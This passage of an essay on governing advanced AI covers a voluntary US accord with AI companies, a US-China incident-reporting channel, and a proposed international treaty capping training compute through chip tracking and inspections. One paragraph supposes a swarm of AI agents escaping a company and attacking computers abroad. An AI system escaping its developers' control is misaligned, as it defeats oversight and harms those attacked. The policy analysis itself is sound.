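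The White House accord is weaker. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises technical controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or specify a single way of testing. A company could therefore keep its promise with an auditor who sees much less than METR does at Anthropic. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which adds that a new government task force will report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of early October, so by about the beginning of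 February 2027.

Laws could make some of these promises mandatory. Anthropic supported bills in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315), all of which The Decoder describes as transparency measures. Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and he wants a government agency to have the power to block a dangerous model. In November he said a law should also require embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei means these requirements as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law overriding the states. Until a law sets the terms of access, a company can narrow them when an evaluator's contract comes up for renewal, and an evaluator with bad news is most likely to need them then.

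### Incidents as a subject for governments

The United States and China also started with incidents. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement called it simply an AI dialogue. The two sides planned their next exchange by November. In his essay that month, Amodei welcomed the steps towards a hotline and called for further cooperation with China on safety, provided the United States kept its restrictions on chip exports.

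The channel resembles the cautious first step that Bohr recommended in 1944, because it lets two rivals discuss a shared danger without revealing their methods. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and attacked computers in China, Chinese officials would need to know quickly that no government had ordered it. The American side would have to reveal that the company had lost control of the agents and roughly what they could do, but not how the company had trained them.

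The channel has weaknesses that Bohr would have recognised. A company may hide an incident from its own government, and each government may suspect the other of reporting only what it could not hide. A government could also use a false report to disguise a deliberate attack. Officials could reduce these doubts by agreeing in advance what counts as an incident and how soon to report it. Each government would still need inspections to confirm that the other had slowed or stopped a dangerous project.

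### Chips in place of uranium

The most detailed recent plan of this kind comes from MIRI, the institute that commissioned Grace's study of Szilard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until researchers know how to do so safely. Learning how could take decades, according to the paper.

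Like Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants, they look for a physical ingredient that governments can count. They choose AI chips, which are expensive and specialised, come from a few manufacturers, and are needed in their thousands to train a leading model. The agreement would treat training runs according to their compute:

- Anyone could carry out a run of fewer than 10²² operations without approval.
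- The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody could carry out a run above 10²⁴.

Training GPT-4 in 2023 took about twenty times as much compute as the upper limit would allow, and even DeepSeek-V3.2, which was relatively cheap to train, took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

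To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones. Governments would combine company records, intelligence, power consumption measurements, surprise inspections and whistleblower reports. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access. Later, devices built into the chips might show whether the owner was training a new model or only running an existing one.

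The numbers show what this would achieve. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Running at full speed without a break, they would pass the lower threshold in

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or a little over a week. They would need a hundred times as long, about two years, to reach the upper one. Somebody with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily but would need a lot of patience to break the absolute ban.

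Better methods would soon weaken that protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, the hidden cluster could match today's two-year run in about 81 days. A single breakthrough could cut the compute needed faster than the trend. The transformer alone may have reduced it by a factor of seven.

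For this reason Scher and colleagues cannot let knowledge spread freely, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan allowed. Their proposed agreement would restrict the research itself, including work on model architectures, data preparation and training algorithms, whereas Breit's committee withheld papers from publication while the physicists kept working. In monitored training runs, developers could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would treat a new method as evidence of forbidden research.

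That creates a problem for safety. A new way of making a model behave well may also change its weights during training, so a developer could not use it in a monitored run until the coalition added it to the list of approved methods. Officials would then face the hard question of whether the method also made models more capable. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and want to keep the rules as narrow as possible, but they see no way for a limit on chips to last without such restrictions.

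### Objections to the draft

Verification is much easier for chips than for ideas. A large data centre uses a great deal of power and relies on suppliers who keep records, but two researchers can share a training algorithm in conversation. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. These measures might catch a large project but would do much less against a small team that tests its ideas on a few chips, and those ideas might reduce the number of chips a later illegal cluster needs.

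The plan, which dates from November 2025, may also be out of date. According to the plan, controls on training would be insufficient once AI could automate much of AI research, because governments would also have to control the use of existing models. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had been the main cause of faster progress since the summer. The draft was designed to leave the use of existing models alone, so if Amodei is right, the coalition would need more intrusive inspection than the plan describes or would have to accept weaker protection.

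Many governments would see the arrangement as an attack on their sovereignty, because it would put inspectors in private data centres, deny chips to countries that did not join, and give the first two seats on its governing council to the United States and China. In response, Scher and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined and which also relies on inspection. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, does not belong to the treaty but admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The precedent is useful but imperfect, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty. Scher and colleagues believe that even one superintelligence would be too many, so they would back the agreement with sanctions and, if those failed, with other action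 to disrupt a forbidden project.

Scher and colleagues accept a veto, unlike Baruch. Their council would approve surprise inspections only by consensus, so as written either founding member, the United States or China, could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. This makes the plan easier for both countries to accept but less reliable as a check on them. Each would still have its own satellites and spies, whose work the agreement is meant to support.

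Disagreement over the order of steps caused trouble in 1946 and would do so again. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. American officials would therefore want to see Chinese data centres before they stopped. Chinese officials would hesitate to list all their chips while US export restrictions remained, because an honest list could help Washington find gaps in them. Each side would also suspect the other of hiding chips.

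Scher and colleagues propose starting with measures that build confidence and make AI development more transparent, then moving in stages to the full agreement. This staged approach has a better chance now than in 1946, because both countries have data centres and could each open a few similar ones at the same time, before either had to stop training. They also would not have to destroy their chips, which could keep running existing models. But a government that kept its chips could quickly resume training if it left the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and estimate that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning of a return to training from a short period to a decade or more. They chose the shorter warning because they thought governments would be more likely to accept an agreement that let them keep using AI.
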